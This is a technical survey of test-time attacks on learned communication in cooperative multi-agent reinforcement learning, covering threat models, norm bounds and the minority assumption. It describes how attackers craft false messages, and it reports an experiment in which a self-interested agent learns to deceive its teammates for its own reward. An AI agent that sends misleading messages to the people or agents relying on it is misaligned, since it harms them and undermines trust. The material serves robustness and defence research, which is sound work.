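# Test-time attacks on learned communication in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: the threat model and the limits of norm bounds

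## How cooperative agents learn to send and use messages

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In the cooperative case, every agent receives the same reward, a number that scores the team's performance at each time step, and training adjusts the agents' behaviour so that the team collects more reward. Often an agent can also send another agent a message at a given time step, which may be a single number, a vector (an ordered list of numbers), a symbol or a piece of text. Communication is learned when training for reward shapes what the messages contain or what receivers do with them. A test-time communication attack alters the messages that reach one agent, the victim, after the team has finished training, without changing any agent's decision rule.

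A standard small example is the traffic simulation in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016), which models a four-way junction on a 14 by 14 grid. Cars enter from four directions, with up to ten on the grid at a time, and each follows a randomly chosen route. At every step, a car either advances one cell or brakes. The team loses 10 points for a collision, which occurs when two cars are in the same cell. There is also a small penalty for time on the road, so the team cannot avoid losing points by keeping every car still. Each car sees only its own cell and the eight around it, so it cannot see a car approaching from another road until the two are close. Even then, neither car can tell whether the other is about to brake.

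Messages help with both problems. With the simplest of the three network types in the experiment, teams had at least one collision in 20.6 per cent of episodes (40-step runs of the simulation) without messages and 2.2 per cent with learned messages. A network with a longer memory narrowed the gap to 9.4 against 1.6 per cent, presumably because a car that remembers what it saw relies less on messages. Messages helped more as the cars' field of view shrank, and with no vision at all the communicating team still succeeded in about 90 per cent of episodes.

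The benefit of communication varies considerably with the task. On a larger map with four connected junctions, the same method cut failures only from 26.9 to 22.5 per cent, with a spread of about six points on each figure. *TarMAC* (2018), which introduced a way to direct messages at particular receivers, reports 97.1 per cent success on a hard version of the junction, compared with 74.1 per cent for teams without messages. For another version, *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) reports about 30 per cent success without messages and cites earlier work that reached 93 per cent with them, so most of the team's success in that case depends on communication.

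### The decision problem

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines in full. At each time step, the environment is in a state *s* that none of the N agents sees directly. Agent *i* receives an observation oᵢ, which carries some information about the state, and chooses an action aᵢ. The agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state and produce one reward for the whole team. Because a single observation rarely identifies the state, each agent keeps a history τᵢ of its observations and actions. Its policy maps this history to an action or to probabilities over actions.

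If every agent could see the state, planning would be much easier, because one could compute the best joint plan and, as Amato notes, give each agent its own part. When each agent sees only part of the state, the time needed to find an optimal plan grows, in the worst case, roughly doubly exponentially. Messages give agents some of the information they cannot observe themselves. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) say in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each observes only part of the state.

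To add communication to the model, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, and Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, give each agent two policies. The message policy ξᵢ determines what agent *i* sends, on the basis of its history. The action policy determines what it does:

πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ, mᵢ)

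This expression is the probability that agent *i* takes action aᵢ, given its own history τᵢ and its incoming messages mᵢ. When every agent sends a message to every other agent, mᵢ contains N − 1 messages, one from each teammate. Sun and colleagues keep those messages as separate inputs. Xue and colleagues allow a protocol that first merges them into one. They also let the message policy depend on incoming messages, so an agent can pass on information it knows only from messages.

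Training aims to make the return as large as possible. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.99, a collision penalty of −10 that falls five steps from now contributes 0.99⁵ × (−10), or about −9.5, to the return, which is the sum of the discounted rewards. In the setting of Foerster and colleagues, sending a message has no direct effect on the environment or the reward, so it can change the return only by changing what some receiver does next.

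### How messages come to carry meaning

At the start of training, a message means nothing. A sender may stumble on a useful signal, but it is rewarded only if the receiver happens to act on the signal correctly. Otherwise, training discourages the sender from trying that signal again. Foerster and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a riddle. Each day a warden brings one randomly chosen prisoner into a room with a light switch, which the prisoner may flip. The prisoner may also announce that everyone has now been in the room, which frees them all if it is true and dooms them all if it is false. The switch acts as a one-bit message to the next visitor. With four prisoners and the experiment's limit of ten steps, a single agent has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies.

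Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats sending a message as another kind of action. Each agent has a neural network that estimates a Q-value for every option, which is the return the agent can expect after choosing it. One group of estimates covers actions in the environment, and a second covers the symbols available as messages. The agent normally takes the top-rated option from each group, but sometimes picks at random in order to explore (5 per cent of the time in the original experiments). Training then corrects the estimates using the rewards the agents receive. The meaning each symbol acquires is arbitrary, since any code works as long as senders and receivers settle on the same one.

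The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), removes much of the guesswork by connecting the sender's output directly to the receiver's network during training. The message is a real number at this stage, and the receiver's error yields a gradient for it, which measures how a small change in the message would raise or lower that error. The gradient passes back into the sender's network, so the sender learns which way to change its message, whereas in RIAL it receives only a reward or no reward. After training, the number becomes a bit, 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise. Little is lost in the conversion because DIAL adds noise to the channel during training, which pushes the numbers into two well-separated groups.

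A toy case in the same paper shows the difference. Agent 1 sees a random bit and sends a bit. Agent 2 sees another random bit and takes one of two numbered actions. The reward is +1 if the two observed bits and the action's number add up to an even sum, and −1 otherwise. Until the agents share a code, either message earns +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so both average to zero and RIAL gives the sender nothing to learn from. DIAL's gradient also depends on what agent 2 saw and did, so the good and bad cases no longer cancel. The experiments fit this account. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL did no better than agents without messages unless all agents shared one network, while DIAL with a shared network did best. In the code DIAL found for three prisoners, one switch position meant that one prisoner had visited before,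 and the other meant that two had.

CommNet, the design of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, keeps messages continuous in use as well as in training. Each agent's network encodes its observation as a vector. Every agent then receives the average of the other agents' vectors,

cⱼ = (sum of the vectors of all agents except *j*) / (N − 1),

combines it with its own, and repeats the exchange, typically twice, before it picks an action. Every step of the exchange is smooth, and a gradient computed from the team's reward can train senders and receivers together. In the traffic task this worked better than symbols: with the simplest network, teams that exchanged discrete symbols still failed in 15.8 per cent of episodes, against 2.2 per cent for CommNet. On an easier junction the two came out close, at 1.1 and 0.3 per cent.

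To find out what the cars communicated, Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran the simulation with only two cars and recorded the message vectors whenever one of them braked. Most vectors were close to zero, but some formed distinct clusters. A car sent vectors from a given cluster when it was at one particular place, or at either of two places. The same vectors coincided with the other car braking at spots that mattered for avoiding a crash. This evidence is correlational and comes from a simplified setting, but it gives a usable idea of what it is for such a message to have meaning, namely that it has a stable link to both the sender's situation and the receiver's action.

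In many experiments, a designer decides what messages contain, and agents share raw observations or follow a fixed protocol. In one task of Sun and colleagues, nine agents search for food of their own colour. An agent that spots a teammate's food sends that teammate eight numbers, its own two coordinates and six sensor readings of the distance to the food. In a second task, ten distributors stock three products, and each reports the demand it has observed as three numbers. Training shapes only how the receiver uses these reports, but the communication still counts as learned in the sense given above. In a third task, on image classification, agents learn what to send. Designed messages are easier to inspect, because a person can check a reported coordinate against a map but usually has no guide to what a learned vector means.

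Later designs have superseded RIAL, DIAL and CommNet but keep their basic scheme. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes successors in which agents learn when to send messages, or learn a graph of who talks to whom. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) train agents to send messages of ten numbers and add a second training goal, making the messages help predict the agents' next observations. They use CommNet and TarMAC as baselines, with uneven results. CommNet was the only baseline to succeed at the harsher settings of a game in which agents hunt prey together, but it failed in some of the StarCraft battles.

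### From training to deployment

Most of these teams learn through centralised training for decentralised execution. The training algorithm may use information that no agent will have during execution, such as the full state or the other agents' policies. It often includes a critic, an extra network that uses this extra information to evaluate joint actions and so guide improvements to each agent's policy. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic is removed or ignored at execution time. Amato says that nobody has formally defined the approach, and he includes in it any use of information in training that is unavailable in execution. Training usually happens in a simulator and execution in the actual environment, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

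The attack literature assumes that policies are frozen at deployment, so each network's parameters stay fixed however well the team performs. An agent still responds to events, because its history grows and many networks carry a memory from step to step, but the rule that turns history and messages into an action no longer changes. The feedback from receiver to sender that DIAL relies on in training also stops, and only the message bits are still sent. Many methods in this family need no communication during execution, but in those that use it, each receiver depends on the messages it gets. A message is benign if it arrives exactly as the sender's trained policy produced it, and in ordinary training every message is benign.

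### The size of a change, and adversarial examples

Any study of altered messages needs a measure of how far the altered message is from the benign one. Suppose a distributor reports demand of (12, 9, 6) for three products and the receiver gets (15, 5, 6). The change is the vector (3, −4, 0), and four measures of its size are common.

| Measure | How to compute it | Size of (3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
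| l_0 | count the entries that are not zero | 2 |
| l_1 | add up the absolute values | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 |
| l_2 | take the square root of the sum of squares | √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 |
| l_infinity | take the largest absolute value | 4 |

The last three are l_p norms. An l_p norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values, each raised to the power p, and l_infinity is the limit as p grows. The l_0 count is not a true norm, because doubling a change leaves the count the same. A norm-bounded attack can make any change whose size is at most a chosen number, epsilon. If epsilon is 4.5, the change above is allowed under l_infinity but too large under l_1 or l_2. Whether a given epsilon is large also depends on the scale of the messages, and learned messages have no natural unit. In one StarCraft task, Pina and colleagues found that message values ranged from about −10 to 10 without their extra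 training goal and from about −4 to 4 with it.

Norm bounds are popular because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a well-trained network give a wrong output. Xue and colleagues describe the attacker's task as finding a small change δ that moves the network's output on x + δ as far as possible from its output on x. A small δ can have a large effect because many small shifts add up. If a network only sums 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, shifting every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight changes the total by 10. Real networks are more complicated, but they also combine many inputs, and a search can find small shifts that push the output in the same direction. Xue and colleagues also cite a physical case, in which researchers tricked a self-driving car into the opposite lane by putting a few small stickers on the ground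 at an intersection. As Sun and colleagues point out, incoming messages are part of the input to a policy network, so an attacker can run the same kind of search over them. However, a numerically small change to a message does not guarantee that its meaning is preserved.

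## Why training on honest messages leaves agents exposed after deployment

A receiver trained only on honest messages has no reason to learn caution. Suppose a car at the traffic junction is right 70 per cent of the time when it judges from its own view whether the crossing is clear, while a teammate's message is always right. The car earns more reward by following the message, so training pushes it to do so. Nothing in training discourages this, because the car never receives a false message and so never crashes by acting on one.

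Now suppose that, after deployment, an attacker reverses the message at a fraction *q* of the steps. The car that follows messages is then right at a fraction 1 − *q* of the steps, which is worse than ignoring messages when *q* exceeds 0.3. If the attacker reverses every message, the car is always wrong, although its own view would have been right 70 per cent of the time. During training, the lost reward would have corrected the policy, but the policy is frozen after deployment, so the car repeats the mistake for as long as the attack lasts.

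This problem is generally called distribution shift, in which inputs at deployment follow a different probability distribution from those in training. The shift can be hard to see with messages because the receiver may have received the altered message thousands of times before. The new element is its pairing with a situation in which no trained sender would have sent it.

Unfamiliar input alone often does little harm. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) matched trained simulated robots against opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These opponents won less than 1 per cent of the time in sumo wrestling and in a game where one robot must run past another, though they won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of penalty shoot-outs. Opponents trained to beat the same robots usually did far better. If messages work the same way, random corruption is a much weaker test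 of a team than messages chosen to make it fail.

The exposure comes from the training objective, not from communication itself. According to *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents trained only for task reward can become so dependent on one another that a single agent's failure or hostility ruins the reward for all of them. The paper proposes measuring how much any co-player can influence an agent's reward, and training agents to keep that influence low while still doing the task. Teams trained this way avoided catastrophic losses when one agent departed from its policy. This fits the account above, since agents become less dependent on one another when training penalizes dependence. Without such a penalty, according to *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues),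 the reward of teams trained only on benign messages dropped sharply when an attacker altered one to three of the eight or nine messages a victim received.

### Points of entry

A false message can originate in the communication link, the sending agent or a sensor. Sun and colleagues give the example of drones that exchange information by radio. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an attacker intercepts a message between two drones and passes on a different one. An attacker can also break into a drone and change its messages before it sends them. Many small connected devices are easy to break into because they have little protection. Even without an attacker, a drone with a faulty sensor can send a false message by reporting a wrong reading.

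A message based on a bad reading is still strictly benign, but it can mislead the receiver. Sun and colleagues include such accidents in their threat model, reasoning that they are no worse than deliberate attacks. That holds as long as the accident affects no more messages than the attacker could.

Encryption and authentication protect the link. Encryption hides the content of a message from anyone without the key, but on its own it may not prevent changes. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted message, so an attacker can reverse the meaning of a one-bit message like those of DIAL without being able to read it. Authentication lets the receiver detect such changes. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver uses the key to check that the tag matches. An outsider without the key cannot produce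 a matching tag for a changed message, but can still block or delay messages.

Neither measure checks whether the content is true. An attacker who controls a sender also controls the device that holds its key. If he makes a distributor report demand of 2 units when customers asked for 12, the device computes a valid tag for the false report, and the receiver's check succeeds. A report from a broken sensor also passes. Authentication identifies the device that sent the message, which helps an investigation afterwards, but the receiver has to decide at once whether to act on the message.

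### A teammate that learns to mislead

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained cooperative teams on three tasks and then replaced one member with a self-interested agent. The agents move on a grid, see only their surroundings and send encoded observations to neighbours within range, which combine them and pass them on.

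- **Coverage.** Six agents explore a 24 by 24 grid with obstacles in 40 per cent of its cells. An agent earns a point for entering a cell that no agent has visited before.
- **Split coverage.** A wall with a single gap divides the grid in two. Six agents start on the left, and only new cells on the right earn points.
- **Path planning.** Sixteen agents share a 12 by 12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Each earns a point for every step it spends at its own goal, up to 50 in an episode, and no two agents can occupy the same cell.

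Each agent has its own reward, but the first stage of training raises the sum of all the rewards, so the agents learn to help one another. In the second stage, the cooperative agents' policies stay fixed while the self-interested agent, *n*, learns to maximise its own reward alone. It follows this gradient:

gₙ = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · Aₙ ]

E denotes an average over episodes, and πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability of agent *j*'s action given all the agents' observations *z*. The advantage Aₙ measures how much better agent *n* did than expected. The gradient ∇ is taken only over agent *n*'s parameters, but the sum includes every agent because agent *n*'s messages affect what its teammates do. When a teammate's action coincides with a better-than-expected outcome for agent *n*, the update changes agent *n*'s messages to make that action more likely, and the formula has no term for harm to the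 team.

In a third stage, the cooperative agents resume training with the self-interested agent present. The table gives the average return of a cooperative agent over 100 episodes.

| Task | Original team, with messages | Self-interested agent present but silent | Self-interested agent sends messages | After further team training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
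| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

When the self-interested agent sent messages, the cooperative agents lost about a third of their return in each coverage task and 69 per cent in path planning. Part of this loss came from the agent's actions, since it also takes cells that others could have covered. When it could not send messages, the losses were 13, 10 and 4 per cent, so most of the damage came through communication. In all three tasks, the misled team did worse on average than a fully cooperative team without messages, which scored 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4. In split coverage, that gap is well within the spread of the results.

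Sending messages more than doubled the self-interested agent's return in all three tasks, from 45.5 to 103.7 in coverage, from 27.6 to 90.9 in split coverage and from 17.8 to 37.7 in path planning. Further training of the team cut the agent's return to 32.9, 10.4 and 5.6, below what it had earned without sending messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok describe the recovered team as on a par with the original, though in open coverage it remained about six points short. Some shortfall is natural when one of the six agents no longer cooperates.

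Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter network to reconstruct a cooperative sender's observation from its message. The reconstructions matched the cells that cooperative agents had covered or the goals they were heading for, but showed false coverage and false goals for the self-interested agent. A bad reconstruction could also have meant that the agent had adopted a different code. But another interpreter, trained on the information that receivers had combined from their messages, showed that the receivers' picture of the covered area also became wrong when the self-interested agent communicated.

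False messages arose only when agents competed for resources. In a control experiment, Blumenkamp and Prorok put the self-interested agent alone in one half of a divided grid and the team in the other, and let them communicate across the divide. Turning the agent's messages on or off made no difference to performance in this setup, but it did when the agent shared a half with the team. This evidence comes from one control environment, but the result makes sense because misleading a teammate brings no reward when the two have nothing to compete for.

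An outside attacker who wants to reduce the team's return has a reason to send false messages even where the agents share no scarce resource, so separating the agents would not remove the threat. The attacker also need not take part in the task. The self-interested agent occupies cells and collects points, and Blumenkamp and Prorok replaced its whole policy, whereas a test-time communication attack alters only messages. For the receivers, such an attack is still very similar to the second stage of the experiment, because their policies are fixed and the incoming messages no longer mean what they meant in training. The recovery in the third stage required further training, which a team with frozen policies does not get.

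### Other ways to attack a team

An attacker can also interfere with a team without touching its messages.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Messages that reach the victim | After training | The victim acts badly while the senders behave as usual |
| Observation | The victim's own sensor readings | After training | The victim acts erratically, and its readings do not match the scene |
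| Action | The action that the environment carries out | After training | An agent does something its policy did not choose |
| Adversarial policy | The behaviour of another agent in the environment | After training | That agent behaves strangely, often at a cost to itself |
| Training-time | Rewards, actions or parameters used in learning | During training | Learning goes badly, or nothing looks wrong until a trigger appears |

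*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists four targets for an outsider who manipulates a single agent's interaction with its environment: the state, the observation, the action and the reward. Since messages are part of a policy's input, a communication attack is formally close to an observation attack confined to the message entries. In practice, though, an attacker who cannot reach a victim's sensors may still be able to reach its radio link or a poorly protected teammate. The victim also has less to check a message against, because messages are most useful when they concern things it cannot see.

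Attacking one agent's observations can make a whole team lose. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to find harmful actions for one member of a StarCraft team, then altered that member's observations to induce those actions. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9 per cent to zero. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that still seem to be trying to behave normally, but whose actions have become chaotic and uncooperative.

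In an action attack, the environment receives a different action from the one the policy chose, even though the policy may have chosen well. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a common test of this kind, in which each cooperative agent's action has a 10, 20 or 40 per cent chance of being replaced by a random valid one. A record of chosen and executed actions would reveal the replacement immediately. In a communication attack, a record of the victim's inputs and actions would show nothing wrong, because the victim does exactly what its policy prescribes for the message it received.

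In an adversarial-policy attack, the attacker controls one agent in the environment and trains it to act in ways that lead a frozen victim into mistakes. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a game where the victim, a runner, has to get past a blocker. Their adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of episodes without ever standing up, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker, and it trained for less than 3 per cent as long as the victim had. To test how it won, the researchers fixed the victim's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value, so that the victim could no longer see its opponent move. The victim then beat the adversary 99 per cent of the time, but its losses to the normal blocker rose from 47 to 78 per cent.

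Messages involve a similar trade-off, because an attacker can exploit the same channel that helps against ordinary opponents or with honest teammates, and closing the channel gives up that benefit. The comparison is limited because these robots were opponents in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to cooperative teams. Its attacker controls one team member and does not need to know the other members' parameters. One network predicts how each victim will respond to the attacker's actions, and a second learning agent proposes victim actions that would hurt the team as a whole. The attacker earns extra reward for steering victims towards those actions.

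Li and colleagues tried this on ten small wheeled robots trained to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks they tested, the controlled robot moved away and the others gathered as usual. Under the new attack, another robot followed and gathered with it instead of with the majority. In a StarCraft battle, the victims split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, then scattered their fire instead of concentrating on one target at a time. An observer could notice the controlled agent's odd movements and the team's loss of coordination.

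Sun and colleagues argue that communication attacks are harder to notice than attacks on actions. An agent whose actions an attacker has changed earns less reward and so draws attention to itself, whereas senders whose messages have been altered behave as before, and it is hard to tell which message was false. The argument holds for the source of an attack, but the victim's bad actions are as visible as in any other attack. Attacks that are harder to notice may also be less likely to succeed. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), which studies attacks on the messages received by a single agent, notes that attacks on communication have a lower success rate, so the attacker has to choose carefully when to attack.

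Attacks during training do the most lasting damage. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes earlier work in which the attacker changes rewards before they reach the learner, or actions before they reach the environment. In the combat experiments of *Towards Comprehensive Testing*, reversing the sign of large rewards produced agents that fled from their enemies, which an observer would notice at once. A backdoor attack trains the victim to take the attacker's chosen actions only when a particular trigger appears, so ordinary tests may not reveal it.

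Some attacks of this kind also alter communication, though not the messages agents use to choose actions. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) study agents that have private rewards and learn by averaging their parameter estimates with their neighbours'. ("Byzantine" faults, in computer science, are faults that can take any form.) A corrupted estimate affects the average and, through it, the policies. Lee and Panagou simulated ten agents learning to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker altered one or two transmissions per time step. The unprotected method and two earlier defences settled at visibly lower rewards than an unattacked team. Their own method, which compares copies of each estimate relayed through different neighbours, matched the unattacked team. In the attacked run alone, the reward curve would level off with no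 obvious sign that it could have gone higher.

An attack during training damages the policy itself, and that damage remains after the attacker leaves. After a test-time communication attack, the victim can act well again once benign messages return, though perhaps not immediately, because false messages can persist in its history. Any harm already done in the environment also remains.

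## What the attacker can change, know and want

A claim that a team withstands communication attacks means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can change, what it knows and what it wants. A defence that works against an attacker who can rewrite three messages completely may fail against one who can shift every message slightly, and vice versa.

### The message-count model

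*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng et al., 2023, conference version) limits how many messages an attacker can alter but not how much it can change them. At each step, the attacker can replace up to C of the N − 1 messages that reach the victim, agent *i*, with anything in the message space M. The victim does not know which messages are false.

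Sun and colleagues represent the attack by a function ν (the Greek letter nu), which takes the N − 1 benign messages and returns the N − 1 messages that the victim receives. The attacker's problem is then

min over ν of E[ rᵢ(0) + γrᵢ(1) + γ²rᵢ(2) + … ],

where at every step *t*

aᵢ(t) ~ πᵢ( · | τᵢ(t), ν(mᵢ(t)) ), and ν(mᵢ(t)) differs from mᵢ(t) in at most C messages.

Here rᵢ(t) is the victim's reward at step *t*, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and the policies. In the second line, the victim draws its action aᵢ(t) from its usual policy, which receives the altered messages instead of the benign messages mᵢ(t).

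In the inventory task, for example, a distributor receives nine reports of three numbers each. With C = 4, the attacker can rewrite up to 12 of these 27 numbers in any way, but they must all belong to the same four reports. (This resembles an l_0 bound on the victim's input, with the changes grouped by message.)

Because the victim's policy is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which its actions are messages and its reward is the negative of the victim's. Sun and colleagues trained attackers this way and regard the result as a worst-case attack. However, training may not find the most damaging attack, so the victim's return could be lower in the true worst case.

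The trained attackers also had less freedom than the threat model allows. In the food task, they could send only numbers between −1 and 1, the range of honest messages. In the image task, the limits were −3 and 3, which Sun and colleagues chose so that altered messages would not be obvious. In the inventory task, the learned attacker could only redistribute a distributor's total observed demand among the three products, so it could not report a false surge in total demand. The theoretical guarantee covers such false surges, but the experiments did not test them.

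### The minority assumption

Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker alters fewer than half of the messages a victim receives, or C < (N − 1)/2. The largest permitted C is N/2 − 1, rounded down when N is odd.

| Agents (N) | Messages the victim receives (N − 1) | Largest C | Benign messages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

For a team of three, the assumption rules out every attack, so a guarantee that depends on it does not protect against even one false message. If one teammate reports that a junction is clear, the other reports that it is blocked, and either report could be false, the victim cannot tell from the messages alone which to believe.

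The limit set by Sun and colleagues applies to each receiver separately. Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, describe it as an assumption that no more than half of the channels in the system are under attack, but a system-wide limit of that size would give the attacker more power. Nine agents exchange 72 messages per step, so an attacker who could alter any 36 of them could alter all eight that reach one victim. Under the per-receiver limit, the attacker can alter only three of those eight, although it can also alter three of the messages sent to each other agent, for a total of 27.

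Sun and colleagues give three reasons for thinking a minority realistic:

- Breaking into or controlling each channel takes resources.
- An attacker who changed most of the messages would be less likely to escape detection.
- Hardware failures usually affect a limited fraction of communications.

The argument from resources is strongest when the agents differ from one another. Identical drones probably run identical software, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one may let the attacker into the rest with little extra work. The attacker's position also matters, because an attacker who controls a relay that carries all the victim's messages can alter every one of them.

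The detection argument has a gap, because an attacker who controls most of the messages can make the honest ones look suspicious. Sun and colleagues propose a detection method that compares the action each message suggests with the median of all the suggested actions. Once most messages are false and agree with one another, the median is false too, and the honest messages stand out. Detection would then have to rely on something else, such as the victim's own observations.

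Suppose that hardware faults make each of eight messages fail independently one time in ten. Four or more then fail together in only about 0.5 per cent of steps, but the chance that this happens at least once in a 200-step episode of the food task is about 63 per cent. Faults with a common cause, such as radio interference or fog that obscures every camera's view, can affect all the messages at once. The minority assumption is therefore reasonable for varied agents with separate connections, and much less so for identical agents that share a link.

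Yuan and colleagues reject the assumption as unrealistic, because in practice any channel may be disturbed. Their attacker can alter every message that every agent receives, but only within a norm bound. They say that without such a bound the problem becomes trivial. An attacker who controlled every message completely could always send the same blank message, so no policy could guarantee more than the best return achievable without communication. Agents can guarantee that return by ignoring their messages. A useful threat model therefore has to limit either the number of altered messages or the size of the changes.

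Counting messages has a weakness too, because it treats them all as equally important. In the food task, an agent sends a message only after seeing a teammate's food, so sometimes a single message has the information the receiver needs, and the attacker needs to alter just that one. An honest majority helps most when honest messages overlap in content, which Sun and colleagues say is usual.

### What the attacker knows

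Sun and colleagues call an attacker white-box if it knows the victim's policy and black-box otherwise. Xue and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one that also knows about any defence. They consider this too idealistic for many real attacks and assume a black-box attacker. But their attacker learns from the team's reward by trial and error, so it needs many practice episodes with the team or a good simulation of it. Sun and colleagues' learned attacker trains in much the same way, but they call it white-box because it knows the victim's reward.

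Readers can therefore learn little from the two labels about what an attacker would need in practice. It helps to ask separately whether the attacker has the policy network's parameters, whether it sees the rewards, whether it can practise, and what it can observe during the attack.

An attacker who has the victim's network parameters can compute how a small change to each message would affect the victim's choice. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo) assumes full white-box knowledge to explore the worst case. Its method calculates gradients at the victim's current input, which includes the victim's private observation. An attacker who has tapped a radio link and stolen a copy of the network would still not normally have that observation.

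Learned messages can be hard to attack without knowing the victim network's parameters. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied simulated drones and self-driving vehicles that share learned encodings of what their sensors detect. This is a perception task without reinforcement learning, but the messages are similar. The attacker can query the victim's network repeatedly and observe its outputs, but even the best methods needed thousands of queries, too many for an attack in real time. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains a substitute network, finds message changes that harm it and uses them against the real network.

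Ordinary transfer attacks were almost completely ineffective, because two networks trained for the same job can encode the same information differently. Reordering the entries of a vector, for example, loses no information but makes the vector useless to a network trained on the original order. Tu and colleagues' attacks worked much better when they assumed that the attacker could intercept real messages and trained the substitute network to produce messages with a similar distribution. A private learned code gives some protection, but less once an attacker can intercept messages. Messages in a known format, such as map coordinates, do not have this protection.

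*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) includes an attacker with no information, who replaces a message with random numbers between −1 and 1, and an attacker with full knowledge, who uses the gradient to choose a harmful change.

### One victim or the whole team

*Finding the Weakest Link* distinguishes single-victim attacks, which change some of the messages that one agent receives, from broadcast attacks, which change messages sent to everyone. A broadcast message has to mislead receivers in different situations. For example, a false report that a junction is clear endangers a car about to enter it but makes no difference to one that has already left. An attacker with a single victim can fit each message to that agent's situation. Sun and colleagues chose this case to test the victim under the harshest attacks.

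The attacker of Yu and colleagues has to find a compromise among receivers. It replaces agent *j*'s message with the one that minimises

the sum, over all agents *i* other than *j*, of P(agent *i* takes its best action).

The best action is the one agent *i* would most probably have chosen without the attack. If a message lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.2 for one receiver and has no effect on three others, the sum falls by 0.7. Another message that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 for all four receivers reduces the sum by 0.8. The attacker therefore prefers the second message, even though each receiver would still choose its best action with probability 0.7.

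The attacker also needs a measure of success. Where all agents share one reward, as in the standard cooperative model, the victim's return and the team's return are the same. They differ in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, where each agent has its own reward. In the food task, an agent loses 0.5 points at every step until it has eaten all its food. If an attack keeps the victim from its food for all 200 steps, the victim loses 100 points. The team's score is the average over nine agents, so it falls by only about 11 points. The agents' actions do not affect one another, so the damage hardly spreads, although a misled victim may find less food to report to its teammates.

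Xue and colleagues have their attacker minimise the team's return rather than the victim's. Such an attacker would rather mislead an agent whose mistakes harm the whole team, like a car that blocks the junction, than one whose mistakes harm only itself. The team's return is useful for studying whether a fleet of drones completes its task, while the victim's return is more useful for studying the safety of a single drone.

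Some attackers pursue an easier goal than minimising the team's return. The attacker in Yu and colleagues' work tries only to change the current action, and the one in Tu and colleagues' work tries to cause errors in object detection. These attackers do not need to predict later rewards, but a changed action or a missed object does not always reduce the team's return.

### Choosing and combining false messages

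An attacker who has hacked three teammates alters messages from the same three senders throughout. An attacker who controls the radio link can alter messages from different senders at each step. The message-count model also allows this, because its limit applies to each step separately. With a limit of C = 3 messages per step, the attacker can alter a message from each of a victim's eight teammates within three steps.

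If the victim remembers messages, the limit on altered messages must apply to every message the policy reads, not only to new arrivals, for the minority assumption to hold. In the food task, each agent keeps a list of the latest message from each teammate, and an old message stays on the list until that teammate sends a new one. An attacker who altered three newly arrived messages per step could in principle fill most of the list with false messages over several steps.

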